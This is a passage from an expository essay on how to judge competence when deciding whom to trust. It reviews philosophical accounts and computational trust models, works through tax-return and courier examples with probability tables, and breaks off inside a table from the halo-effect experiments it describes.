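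In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Katherine Hawley puts even more weight on limits. She had earlier defined trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it (quoted in Carter, *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*, 2019). In the book she describes a trustworthy person as one who avoids unfulfilled commitments, which people can do by keeping their promises and by promising only what they can do. A plumber of modest skill who turns down difficult jobs can therefore be more trustworthy than a brilliant one who accepts every job.

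On Hawley's view, people with unreliable resources, such as an irregular income, poor health or a car that often breaks down, find it harder to foresee whether they can keep a promise. To remain trustworthy, they must refuse more requests than others do, although they may be just as skilled and well-meaning.

People don't always need to know their limits to succeed. An apprentice may wire a socket perfectly while believing that she can't. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) nevertheless hold in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that a trustor should believe that the trustee knows they can do the task, since it is difficult to trust someone who doesn't trust themselves. The importance of this self-knowledge depends on who chooses the tasks. If a master electrician gives the apprentice only jobs that she can do, her doubts may slow her down a little. If she decides alone which jobs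 to accept and when to call for help, a mistaken view of her limits can be as dangerous as a lack of skill.

### Is planning a kind of knowledge?

Leeftink and colleagues have a good reason to count planning as knowledge, because people can state a plan, write it down, check it and pass it on. A driver who has made a round before only needs to remember the order of stops, and a dispatcher can give that order to a driver who hasn't made it.

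Having a plan, however, is different from being able to make one. Leeftink and colleagues write of "being able to come up with an adequate plan", which is an ability. This ability improves with practice, and someone who has all the relevant facts may still lack it. For example, a driver can know every street and every customer's opening hours and still choose a route that reaches two customers after they have closed. In this respect, planning is more like a skill than like knowledge of facts.

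In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Banu similarly imagines a colleague with long experience and an impressive record of finished projects, whom one hesitates to trust because she repeatedly fails to fit her expertise to what the present project needs. The colleague has the technical skills but not the judgement to apply them well. Banu therefore defines competence as having the necessary abilities and being able to understand, assess and choose the best way to use them. Much of this is planning, or working out suitable steps, but it also includes grasping what the other person needs.

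Henderson and Cockburn's work on architectural competence offers some evidence that an organisation can have the parts it needs without being able to combine them. A company may have excellent chemists and biologists and still discover few drugs if they don't exchange information. Communication between departments is only loosely like one person's planning, and Banu's colleague is a thought experiment. Neither proves that planning is a separate component of individual competence, but together they suggest that a trustor should assess planning separately, even if it is classed as knowledge. If one score covers facts, scope and planning, a driver with an excellent memory for streets can get a high score and still be unable to organise a day's work.

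The more a trustor leaves open, the more planning ability the trustee needs. In the formal model of Leeftink and colleagues, the plan belongs to the trustor, who divides it into sub-plans for the trustee to carry out. This leaves the trustee with much less to plan. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, an overconfident trustor delegates too openly, leaving choices and plans to a trustee who cannot make them, while an overcautious one specifies the task in such detail that the trustee's intelligence and local knowledge go to waste. A removal firm might reasonably give a new driver a list of stops in order, and an experienced one only the names of the customers.

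### Are resources part of competence?

People seem unsure whether resources are part of competence. They wouldn't call a surgeon incompetent because the power failed during an operation, but they also wouldn't entrust a delivery to a courier without transport. Researchers who have studied this mostly agree that success depends on both the person and the circumstances, but they disagree about how much of this to call competence.

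The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Carter adapts to trust, defines a competence as a disposition to perform well in a domain. He gives it three layers: seat, shape and situation. In his example of driving, the seat is the capacity in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps even while asleep or drunk. Shape is her present condition, and to be in proper shape she must be awake, sober and alert. Situation covers external conditions such as the road surface and the light. Sosa calls the seat alone the innermost competence, seat and shape together the inner competence, and all three the complete competence.

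Sosa thus counts circumstances as part of competence, but he keeps a separate name for what the driver has without them. Philosophers still discuss whether something that depends on circumstances can belong to the person. In *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, Gómez Alonso (2021) proposes that competences are sensitive to context yet intrinsic to those who have them.

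Other philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. Carter illustrates it with a prosecutor, Akira, who stands in the courtroom, alert and holding all the documents she needs to convict the defendant. She has the specific ability to prosecute this case now. In a second version of the story, someone has drugged her, taken the documents and locked her in the basement. She has lost the specific ability, because she would certainly fail if she tried, but she still has the general ability to prosecute. Zakira, who is drugged and locked in the same basement, has neither ability, because she would not know how to proceed even in the courtroom with the documents in front of her.

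The test for a general ability is whether a person would succeed reliably enough if they tried in suitable conditions. Which conditions are suitable, and how reliable is enough, depend on the activity. Driving badly without enough oxygen on an abnormally slippery road does not show that a person can't drive. A baseball player who hits safely in about 30% of attempts may be competent, but a cyclist who falls off more than half the time is not.

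In Sosa's layers, the driver's skills and knowledge belong to the seat and the van belongs to the situation, but the division of Leeftink and colleagues has no clear place for shape. A drunk driver may have the skill, the knowledge and the van, so a trustor who checked only these three would let that person drive. One could treat sobriety as a resource or say that drink lowers skill for a few hours, but the account doesn't specify either. It also doesn't cover conditions such as ice on the road, which are not assets anyone possesses.

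Computer scientists have separated ability from circumstances more strictly. In the 1990s Bernd van Linder, Wiebe van der Hoek and John-Jules Meyer developed a logic for reasoning about artificial agents in which ability and opportunity are independent. Ability covers the agent's own powers, and opportunity covers what the circumstances allow. One of their illustrations is a lion in a zoo, which is able to eat a zebra but never gets the opportunity. They define when it is practically possible for an agent to bring about a result *φ* by an action *α* as follows:

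PracPoss(*α*, *φ*) = A*α* ∧ ⟨do(*α*)⟩*φ*.

A*α* means that the agent has the ability to do *α*, and ⟨do(*α*)⟩*φ* means that it has the opportunity to do *α* with the result *φ*. ∧ means "and", so the agent needs both. In this logic, an agent "can" bring about the result only if it also *knows* that this is practically possible. A driver who doesn't know there is a van in the yard has the ability and opportunity to make the delivery, but in this sense he cannot make it.

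Melvin Blumberg and Charles Pringle drew a similar distinction in organisational psychology. In *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research* (1982), they complained that psychologists explained people's performance at work by ability and motivation and neglected what their working conditions allowed them to do. They proposed that performance depends on capacity, willingness and opportunity, and that a severe lack of any one limits performance however strong the other two are. Capacity is ability in a broad sense that includes health and energy, so the drunk driver would fall short on capacity. Opportunity includes tools, materials, time, information and help from colleagues, to the extent that these are beyond the worker's direct control.

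Leeftink and colleagues do not consider who controls a resource, which is a useful test. If a van breaks down through neglect, the breakdown is evidence about whoever owned and neglected it, whether that was the driver or the employer. Information is harder to classify. A driver who uses satellite navigation may not know the route himself, and his employer can treat the device as a resource that makes up for this until the signal fails.

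Counting resources as competence helps a trustor who needs one particular job done, because the job can't go ahead without the resources. It also suits organisations better than individuals. A hospital's competence at diagnosis depends on its scanners, and it would be odd to judge the hospital without counting what it owns. Even in studies of firms, though, writers find it helpful to keep the two concepts apart. *Competence and resource architectures*, a management article, defines resources and competences separately and maps how they connect. It also distinguishes competences that customers notice, such as fast delivery, from less visible ones that support them.

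If resources count as part of competence, a person's competence can change when nothing about the person has. A driver becomes incompetent when his van breaks down at nine and competent again when the garage returns it at noon. His record also becomes harder to interpret, because years of punctual deliveries may reflect a reliable van more than good driving. And a trustor may reject a capable person who lacks only something that would be easy to lend. This mistake is most likely with people who have little money, because their skills are the easiest to overlook when they are judged by what they own.

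Treating resources as either present or absent creates another difficulty. It works for being of legal age, but money, time and space in a van come in amounts. Leeftink and colleagues allow for this later in their paper, where a resource may also take a value between 0 and 1. Even then, whether the amount is enough depends on the task, since a van that holds one wardrobe is big enough for a customer with one wardrobe but too small for a customer with six.

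A trustor can keep most of the advantages by including resources in the assessment but recording them separately, along with who is to supply them. A customer who needs a delivery today should count the van the driver will have. An employer who owns a fleet should ignore whether applicants have vans and assess how they drive. Someone assessing an AI system must likewise decide whether to count its tools and computing budget.

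### What a single probability hides

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a trustor's estimate of how likely the trustee is to succeed comes from beliefs about the trustee and the circumstances. Without those beliefs, they say, one can neither explain the estimate nor find a sensible way to change it. This is their reply to the objection that only the estimate matters and the detail behind it is unnecessary. Many economists and game theorists have treated trust as just the probability that a person assigns to another's helpful action, and the economist Oliver Williamson concluded that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commerce. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right if trust were only a probability.

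They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father will ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will harm her. He won't care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that starts with the probability cannot explain why only some of this information is relevant.

Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore divide the chance of success into an internal part, the trustee's competence and willingness, and an external part, which covers opportunities, resources and possible interference. They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of the trustor's beliefs that the trustee has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it and will do it. The strength of the last belief is the product of the strengths of two others, that the trustee intends to do the task and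 that the intention will persist. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary couriers.

| Courier | Opportunity | Ability | Will do it | Degree of trust | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an old van | .60 | .95 | .95 | .54 | Lend a better van |
| Is a beginner | .95 | .60 | .95 | .54 | Give training or an easier route |
| Has a better offer elsewhere | .95 | .95 | .60 | .54 | Pay more, or pay on delivery |

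All three have a degree of trust of .54, but the same money would have very different effects depending on which value it raised. Raising the weak value to .95 lifts the degree of trust to .86, while raising one of the others from .95 to 1 lifts it only to .57. An employer who knew only the .54 might send the courier with the old van on a training course, which would barely improve the deliveries.

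Ability is still a single number in this calculation, and it can hide differences of the same sort. The beginner may not know the streets, drive badly or be unable to plan a route. A map would help with the first problem, a month of practice with the second and a ready-made list of stops with the third, but each would do little for the other two. This is the best argument for Leeftink and colleagues' division, and it holds whether or not resources are part of competence. Castelfranchi and Falcone place resources outside the trustee and Leeftink and colleagues place them inside, but both views imply that the employer should check the van.

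Multiplying the strengths of the separate beliefs is harder to justify, because it assumes they are independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone also observe that trusting someone's abilities includes trusting them to create opportunities and deal with obstacles. An experienced courier whose van breaks down may be able to hire another within the hour, so the .60 for opportunity is too low for her because it ignores her ability to deal with the breakdown.

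Castelfranchi and Falcone claim that two trustors, or even the same one, may decide differently when the probability is the same but its composition differs. Someone may refuse to rely on a person they trust completely because the task is impossible, yet take a chance on a doubtful person when the task is easy. This is plausible as a description of how people behave, but it is less clear that they *should* decide differently if the stakes are equal, they cannot change anything and they will never deal with the trustee again. A customer choosing a courier for a single parcel this afternoon can reasonably go by the overall chance of delivery. The composition matters more to an employer who can buy a van or who will need the same couriers next year.

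## How can a trustor calculate whether an agent is competent for a task?

An employer who wants to know why a courier might fail needs separate scores for skills, knowledge and resources, and a rule for turning them into a decision. Leeftink and colleagues propose such a rule for multi-agent systems. They object that most earlier models in their field represent trust as a single number or a yes or no, and that some calculate it from past dealings without distinguishing kinds of task.

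### The formulas

The trustor divides its plan into sub-plans, each with its own goal. For each sub-plan it scores the trustee's knowledge, skills and resources on a scale from 0 to 1. It then sets a threshold for each component, which is the lowest score it will accept for that sub-plan. In slightly simplified notation, the condition for a trustee *p* to be competent for sub-plan *i* is:

ΘK(*p*, *i*) ≥ TK(*t*, *i*) ∧ ΘS(*p*, *i*) ≥ TS(*t*, *i*) ∧ ΘR(*p*, *i*) ≥ TR(*t*, *i*) → C(*p*, *i*).

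K, S and R stand for knowledge, skills and resources. Θ, the Greek capital theta, is the trustee's score, T is the threshold of the trustor *t*, and C means "is competent for". The arrow means "if … then". In words, if the trustee reaches all three thresholds for a sub-plan, it is competent for that sub-plan. Another formula extends this to the whole plan *P* and the goals *G* that the plan achieves:

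(∀*i* ∈ *P*: C(*p*, *i*)) → C(*p*, *G*).

Here ∀ means "for every", so a trustee that is competent for every sub-plan is competent for the goals of the plan.

Each threshold depends on both the trustor and the sub-plan. A trustor can therefore demand more knowledge from whoever calculates its tax than from whoever posts the form, and a cautious trustor can reject an agent that a bolder one accepts. Leeftink and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure the scores, so anyone who applies the model has to supply a test for the domain, such as one that shows whether the trustee can drive a car. Their model also gives separate results for competence, benevolence and integrity, so a trustor can see when an agent is able but dishonest.

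### A tax return

Suppose a trustor wants an agent to do its tax return, and divides the job into three sub-plans: collecting the year's records, calculating the tax and filing the form. For each sub-plan, it sets thresholds of 0.6 for knowledge, 0.6 for skills and 1 for resources. Agent A knows more about tax than agent B and makes fewer mistakes, but has no access to the bank and wage records. The table gives imaginary scores for both agents, in the order knowledge, skills, resources.

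| Sub-plan | Thresholds | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the records | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.7, 0.7, 1 |
| Calculate the tax | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 1 |
| File the form | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 1 |
| Average of the nine scores | | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reaches every threshold | | No | Yes |

A trustor that goes by the average will choose A, even though A cannot start. A's advantage of 0.2 in six scores adds up to more than the 1 it loses for the missing records. The problem gets worse as plans get longer. With ten sub-plans instead of three and the same single gap, A would average 0.90 against B's 0.80 and still be unable to start. Giving more weight to resources would help in this case, but no fixed set of weights guarantees that one indispensable item will decide the result.

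A trustor that uses the thresholds will choose B. It can also see that A fails only one of nine comparisons, because it lacks access to the records. Once A has access, its average rises to 0.93 and it reaches every threshold. Both agents are then competent, so the trustor needs a further rule to prefer A, such as taking the highest average among the agents that qualify. The trustor could also let B collect the records and A do the rest, since the model judges competence separately for each sub-plan. Leeftink and colleagues expect trustors to divide work among several collaborators, but do not describe how.

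A drawback of thresholds is that the trustor ignores how far each score is above or below them. With a threshold of 0.6 for knowledge, an agent that scores 0.59 fails even if its skills are perfect, while an agent that scores 0.6 passes as easily as one that scores 0.9. If the trustor raised this threshold to 0.75, B would fail too and no agent would qualify. The result therefore depends heavily on the thresholds, but Leeftink and colleagues give no method for choosing them. For more complex decisions, they suggest using the scores directly instead.

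Other models let strengths make up for weaknesses. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) calculates an artificial agent's trust in a human teammate as a weighted sum of its beliefs about the human's ability, benevolence and integrity, for a given task and environment. With equal weights, a completely kind and honest person with no ability would score 0.67, so the sum is a poor way to choose an agent for a task that needs a minimum of each quality. It may still describe how people come to trust, since Poon's survey of office workers found that high ability could make up for lower integrity when a supervisor seemed benevolent.

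### "If" and "only if"

The arrows in both formulas run in one direction, so they make the conditions sufficient for competence but not necessary. Agent A misses a threshold, so strictly the formula implies nothing about whether A is competent. In their prose, however, Leeftink and colleagues treat the conditions as necessary, writing that an agent must be competent for every sub-plan to be competent for the plan. Without this stronger reading, the trustor in the tax return example would have no ground for rejecting A.

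One could repair the formulas by changing each arrow from "if" to "if and only if". This seems right for a sub-plan but goes too far for the whole task, because the second formula concerns the goals of the plan, and Leeftink and colleagues remark in a footnote that different plans may achieve the same goals. Agent A cannot carry out the trustor's plan, but it might still complete the return without seeing the records, by asking the tax office for the figures that the bank and the employer have already sent there.

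The formulas also leave out the trustee's planning. Leeftink and colleagues count planning as knowledge, but the formulas score knowledge only for sub-plans that the trustor has drawn up. If the trustor forgets that it earned rent from a flat, an agent that passes all nine comparisons may file a wrong return. A trustor that doubts its plan could add "work out what this return involves" as a sub-plan with its own thresholds. But it would not know the other sub-plans until it had the result, so it could not check in advance that the agent was competent for them.

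### How small risks add up

Neither formula contains a probability, so a score of 0.7 for skills does not mean that the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Leeftink and colleagues do not explain what the score means beyond being higher than 0.6. A trustor could give the numbers a meaning by accepting an agent for a sub-plan only if it succeeds in at least 95% of attempts. But if a plan has ten sub-plans and the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, its chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

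| Success rate at each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent can therefore be competent for every sub-plan and still fail the whole plan two times out of five. The verdict also depends on how the trustor divides the work. With a threshold of 95%, the agent fails if the trustor treats the job as one task, because it completes the job only 60% of the time, but it passes if the trustor divides the job into ten parts and applies the same threshold to each. To be 95% sure of the whole, the trustor has to demand about 99.5% at each of the ten steps. The model lets the trustor set any thresholds, but its formulas don't link them to the number of steps.

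Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent. If all of an agent's failures have the same cause, such as days when its connection is down, then all ten steps fail together and the agent completes the plan up to 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same attempt at the plan, the ten 5% risks add up and the agent succeeds only half the time. If the agent notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of completing the plan to about 98%. A trustor who knows only the success rates of single steps can't tell which of these cases applies.

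The scores are also uncertain. A score of 0.7 may rest on two past tasks or two hundred, and the formulas treat both the same way. Leeftink and colleagues label each benevolence value with the trustor who estimated it, because a trustor can only go by how benevolent the trustee seems. They don't label competence scores this way, so two trustors who have seen different evidence about an agent would have to give it the same score, although they may use different thresholds.

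Leeftink and colleagues mention a small simulation and link to its code, but they report no numerical results and leave experimental verification of the model to future work. Unlike today's language models, the agents in their implementation are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, in which a programmer can look up what the agent knows. The argument for thresholds over averages therefore relies on examples like the tax return, which show that averaging can go wrong but not how often.

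### Learning a score from past tasks

Leeftink and colleagues also postpone the question of how a trustor should revise its scores with experience, which researchers on multi-agent systems had been working on for years. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey of the field, distinguishes models in which an agent learns from its own dealings, models in which it relies on what others report, and models in which it reasons about the other party's character and motives. Competence scores can draw on all three, but the simplest models use only the trustor's own experience.

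Griffiths (2005), in *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust*, has each agent keep four numbers between 0 and 1 about every possible partner. They represent how far it trusts the partner to complete a task, to keep to the expected cost, to finish on time and to reach the expected quality. After each task the agent checks which of these expectations the partner met and adjusts the four numbers. If *T* is the current value and *ω* a weight that reflects how strongly the agent reacts, the new value is

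*T* + *ωT*(1 − *T*) after a success, and *T* − *ωT*(1 − *T*) after a failure.

The weight may differ between successes and failures, so that an optimist gains trust quickly and loses it slowly. With a weight of 0.5, trust of 0.5 rises to 0.625 after a success or falls to 0.375 after a failure. Trust of 0.9 falls only to 0.855 after a failure, so a partner with a good record loses little trust for an occasional mistake. A partner that starts at 1 would keep complete trust after any number of failures, since 1 − *T* is then zero, but trustors can avoid this by starting lower. Griffiths offers the formulas only as simple rules that a designer may replace. Without new experience, trust drifts back towards its starting value.

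Griffiths's agents choose a partner using a weighted product, in which they raise each factor to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The weights add up to 1. If one partner has 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for timeliness, and another has 0.6 for both, their plain averages are 0.65 and 0.60. With equal weights, however, both products are 0.60, because multiplication penalises an uneven record and a plain average does not. Before multiplying, Griffiths sorts the trust values into numbered bands so that tiny differences, such as that between 0.5 and 0.50001, matter little. The lowest band counts as 1 rather than 0, so even a complete lack of trust in one respect lowers the product without ruling a partner out, as a threshold would.

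These four numbers describe the results of a task but not their causes, so a trustor cannot tell from them whether a tax return was late because the agent lacked skill, planning, resources or willingness. Griffiths accepts this and treats each number as covering both whether the partner can do the task and whether it will. He also averages over all kinds of task because separate records for each kind would take more computing, but he says the two approaches can be combined.

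Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues, in *The impact of competence and benevolence in a computational model of Trust*, do separate competence from benevolence. Tom van Engers is also an author of the model with thresholds. They estimate an agent's competence by averaging the outcomes of its past dealings with anyone in the same or a similar situation. If the evidence comes only from other situations, they reduce it in proportion to how far the trustor trusts the agent in general. With no evidence, the trustor must weigh the possible loss against the benefit, using the probability that the agent will perform the task, which a trustor without evidence doesn't know.

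Deljoo and colleagues simulated organisations that help one another against cyber attacks. One agent's estimated competence rose from 0.28 after 20 rounds to 0.88 after 100, and they take such results to confirm that long relationships improve competence. However, they describe no practice or training that could have made the agents better, so the estimate seems to combine how able an agent is with how much the trustor has seen of it. More evidence ought to make an estimate more certain, but should raise it only if the evidence is favourable.

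### Working out an estimate

A standard method from statistics keeps the success rate and the amount of evidence apart. Suppose that an agent has succeeded in 18 of 20 past tasks. Before seeing this record, the trustor regarded every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The estimated chance of success at the next task of the same kind is then

(successes + 1) / (tasks + 2) = 19 / 22 = 0.86.

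The added 1 and 2 come from the prior. They pull the estimate towards one half, and this effect shrinks as evidence accumulates. An agent that has succeeded in its only task gets 0.67, and one that has succeeded in 180 of 200 gets 0.90.

The trustor may want to use the same record for a different task. If the 20 tasks were tax returns for employees and the new one is for a small business, the record is relevant but counts for less. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply every past task by a similarity weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.2, the 18 successes count as 3.6 and the 20 tasks as 4, so the estimate is

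(3.6 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.77.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the weight. Its last column gives the probability that the agent's true success rate for the new task is at least 0.6.

| Similarity weight | Record as counted | Estimated chance of success | Probability that the true rate is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 0.86 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 97% |
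| 0.2 | 3.6 of 4 | 0.77 | 84% |
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 40% |

If the trustor's threshold is a success rate of 0.6, the agent passes whether the weight is 1 or 0.2. With a weight of 0.2, however, there is about a one in six chance that its true rate is below the threshold. A formula that compares only the estimate with the threshold would give the same result for both weights. The trustor may accept this risk for a small business with simple accounts, but want more evidence if a mistake would mean a large fine.

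As the weight falls, the estimate moves towards 0.5 rather than 0, which is reasonable only if an unknown agent has about an even chance of success. *A Situation-Aware Computational Trust Model for Selecting Partners* (Urbano, Rocha and Oliveira, 2011) quotes an example from Stephen Marsh, one of the first researchers on computational trust, who might trust his brother to drive him to the airport but certainly not to fly the plane. If the brother has driven there safely 20 times out of 20 and driving counts towards flying with a weight of 0.2, the formula gives him a 0.83 chance of flying the plane safely. Even a weight of zero would give 0.5. The uniform prior is unsuitable here because almost nobody can fly an airliner without training. If the trustor starts instead from a prior equivalent to one success in 100 attempts, the same driving record gives about 0.05. For unfamiliar tasks, what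 the trustor knows about people or agents in general can therefore matter more than the agent's own record.

The prior also determines how a trustor treats strangers. An agent that has succeeded in only two of 20 tasks gets an estimate of 0.14, but it can raise this to 0.50 by leaving and coming back under a new name. Ramchurn and colleagues list this among the basic problems of open systems, where agents can join and leave as they like. A trustor can discourage it by giving newcomers a low starting estimate, but then capable newcomers will find it hard to get work.

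### Where does the similarity weight come from?

The weight of 0.2 in the example was an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Researchers have tried to obtain such weights from word meanings, measured distances between situations, and the agent's pattern of failures.

Osman, Sierra and colleagues (2011), in *Trust and Matching Algorithms for Selecting Suitable Agents*, judge competence by how similar in meaning a new task is to what the agent has done before. They expect a seller with a good reputation for beer to do better with wine than with fish, because beer and wine are closer together in a hierarchy of concepts. Two concepts are more similar when fewer steps separate them in the hierarchy and when the concept that covers both is more specific. The chance that an agent will do what it has promised is the chance that it *can* do it multiplied by the chance that it *will*.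 To estimate whether it can, the trustor finds the most similar thing the agent has done successfully for each requirement of the new task, then uses the lowest of these similarities as the estimate.

Suppose a business tax return requires an agent to read invoices, calculate income tax and calculate value-added tax, and the agent's closest past successes have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to these tasks, respectively. Its estimated capability is the lowest value, 0.3, rather than the average, 0.67. Taking the lowest value resembles a threshold, since being good at reading invoices cannot make up for being weak at value-added tax. Osman and colleagues consider this choice optimistic and mention multiplying the similarities as a more pessimistic alternative, which would give 0.22.

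Competence is measured only by the past success most similar to the task, so an agent that has done a task once and failed at it 99 times counts as fully capable. The failures lower only the estimate of whether the agent *will* do the task, so an agent that tries honestly and keeps failing looks unwilling. The overall prediction may still be about right, but a trustor deciding whether to offer training or a better reward would be misled.

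A hierarchy of concepts also reflects how people classify things, and competence at one task may not carry over to another that shares its label, such as "translation". Osman and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of similarity suits every purpose, and they let users substitute their own.

Other researchers describe each situation by a few features and measure the distance between situations. *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling* gives evidence less weight the further its situation is from the present one. Its tests suggest that this works much better than using a general level of trust when the situation affects how partners behave. However, Urbano and colleagues point out that someone has to set the distances in advance and use the same ones for every agent, even though agents have different weaknesses.

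They compared the two approaches with a third in a simulated textile market, where orders differ in fabric, quantity and delivery time. With the distances they used, a supplier's successful delivery of cotton at medium notice has a weight of 0.69 as evidence for an order of cotton at short notice, and 0.72 for an order of voile at medium notice. If the supplier struggles with short notice, the delivery is good evidence that it can fill the voile order but almost no evidence that it can fill the cotton order, yet the method gives the two nearly equal weight.

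Urbano and colleagues' method, Contextual Fitness, looks for each supplier's weaknesses in its record. Every time a buyer considers a supplier, the program builds a decision tree, a series of questions that best separates the supplier's past successful contracts from its failed ones. If the new order matches a pattern of failure, such as cotton at short notice, the program multiplies the supplier's general trust score by 0, and otherwise by 1. A buyer can still choose a supplier with a score of 0 if nobody better is available.

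In the simulation, 20 buyers chose among 50 suppliers over 60 rounds, and the researchers ran each experiment 15 times. Most suppliers had one weakness, such as large quantities. They failed 95% of the orders that matched it and 5% of all others, so even a buyer who knew every weakness could expect only about 95% of its contracts to succeed. The table gives the share of contracts that succeeded.

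| Suppliers | General trust only | Distances fixed in advance | Contextual Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has one weakness | 83.95% | 86.01% | 90.57% |
| A third instead fail half of all orders at random | 81.08% | 80.73% | 87.38% |
| Most weaknesses change halfway through | 80.78% | 81.66% | 86.93% |

When suppliers had stable weaknesses, buyers who used general trust fell 11 percentage points short of the 95% limit, while buyers who used Contextual Fitness fell short by fewer than five. This was partly because buyers with only a general score kept returning to suppliers that had done well early on, even for orders they handled badly. Buyers who could recognise a particular weakness tried more suppliers and found better ones. When a third of the suppliers were simply unreliable, fixed distances gave no advantage over ignoring the situation.

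The simulation suits Contextual Fitness unusually well. Urbano and colleagues defined the suppliers' weaknesses by the same three features that the decision tree uses, so the tree was very likely to find the relevant one. In one example, a supplier had completed six contracts and failed one, a large order of chiffon, and the program classified it as failing at large orders in general. That is a sensible guess in this market, although suppliers also fail one order in 20 by bad luck. Outside the simulation, an accountant's single failure could be related to the client, the software, the time of year or many other things that nobody recorded. To learn real weaknesses from short records, a trustor needs to know beforehand which features are likely to matter.

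A trustor could estimate the weight most directly from agents that have done both tasks. The weight should be high if agents that succeed with employees' tax returns usually succeed with business returns too, and close to zero if success at one hardly predicts success at the other. The trustor can find out whether two tasks belong to the same domain in the same way. However, this method requires records of many agents, and the result holds only for agents similar to them.

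### From outcomes to components

Even a weighted success rate is a single number, while the model of Leeftink and colleagues needs separate scores for knowledge, skills and resources. One way to get them is to record why each failure happened. If one of the agent's two failures in 20 tasks came from missing records that it had no means of obtaining, that task didn't test its skill at calculating tax. Excluding the task leaves 18 successes in 19, which raises the skill estimate from 0.86 to 0.90, and the missing records count against the agent's resources. But this only works if the trustor can see the cause. A trustor who sees only the finished return and a letter from the tax office may be unable to tell a slip from a gap in the agent's knowledge.

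Watching the agent work provides more evidence than the result alone. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, discuss how a machine could infer a human teammate's internal qualities, which they call *krypta*, from visible behaviour, which they call *manifesta*. Previous performance, for instance, is a visible sign of ability. Which qualities matter depends on the task. Ability may be all that counts on an assembly line, but a rescue team also needs integrity because it faces moral decisions. Centeio Jorge and colleagues list several techniques for calculating krypta from manifesta, but say that nobody had yet successfully tested one by estimating people's trustworthiness while interacting with them. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*,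 still call building trust into human-robot collaboration a critical challenge.

Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describe a task by the capabilities it requires and an agent by the capabilities it has proven. The model covers both a human's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in a human, so a team can use it to decide whether the human or the robot should do the next task. It also works for tasks the agent has never tried, as long as their requirements are known, because the trustor can compare tasks by the requirements they share instead of judging their overall similarity.

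Comparing capabilities with requirements can also add the uncertainty that the thresholds of Leeftink and colleagues lack. Suppose the trustor knows only that an agent's skill at calculating tax lies between 0.5 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. If the task requires 0.6, three quarters of that range is high enough, so there is a 75% chance that the agent is skilled enough. If the task requires 0.8, the chance is 25%. Each new result can narrow the range. Success at a task that requires 0.7 makes values below 0.7 less plausible, and failure at an easy task makes high values less plausible, provided that the agent was trying and had what it needed.

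This replaces the problem of measuring similarity with the problem of listing capabilities. Somebody has to decide that a business tax return requires, for example, 0.8 in calculation and 0.6 in knowledge of value-added tax, and has to use the same scale for every task and every agent. If the list leaves out a capability that the task needs, such as recognising a forged invoice, the trustor will confidently predict success and be wrong. For routine work, the trustor can use a long record of successes and failures to correct the list. A new kind of task has no such record, so the accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the trustor understands what the task involves.

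## Do people carry judgements of competence from one domain into another?

People who hire an accountant or ask a program for advice form an impression of the person or program, and they often apply it to tasks on which they have no evidence. Most never work out how similar those tasks are to the ones they have seen done. A client who is pleased with her tax return may go on to trust the accountant's opinion of a house.

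### Halo effects

The *halo effect* is the tendency for an evaluation in one area to influence an evaluation in another. Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of a man's intelligence, physique and character were more closely correlated than seemed plausible.

People can sometimes reasonably infer competence in one domain from competence in another. Scores on different mental tests correlate, so someone who learns that a stranger plays excellent chess has some reason to expect the stranger to be slightly better than average at arithmetic. To show that people are making a mistake, an experimenter has to ensure that the two qualities are unrelated and that participants can find this out.

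Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether people carry judgements of competence from one domain into another, using political opinions and a meaningless sorting task. American adults alternated between saying whether they agreed with political statements and guessing which coloured shapes were "blaps". After each answer, they saw how one of four "sources" had answered, and for the shapes they also learned whether the source was right. Participants believed the sources were earlier participants, but they were computer programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing.

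Participants saw each source classify 20 shapes and rated its competence at the task from 0 to 100. For each of 120 more shapes, they chose which of two sources to consult, expecting a bonus for good performance. The table gives the results of two experiments, with 97 and 101 people. Someone with no preference would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source's politics | Right about shapes | Rated competence (experiment 1, 2) | Share of choices (experiment 1, 2) |
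|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 80% | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% |
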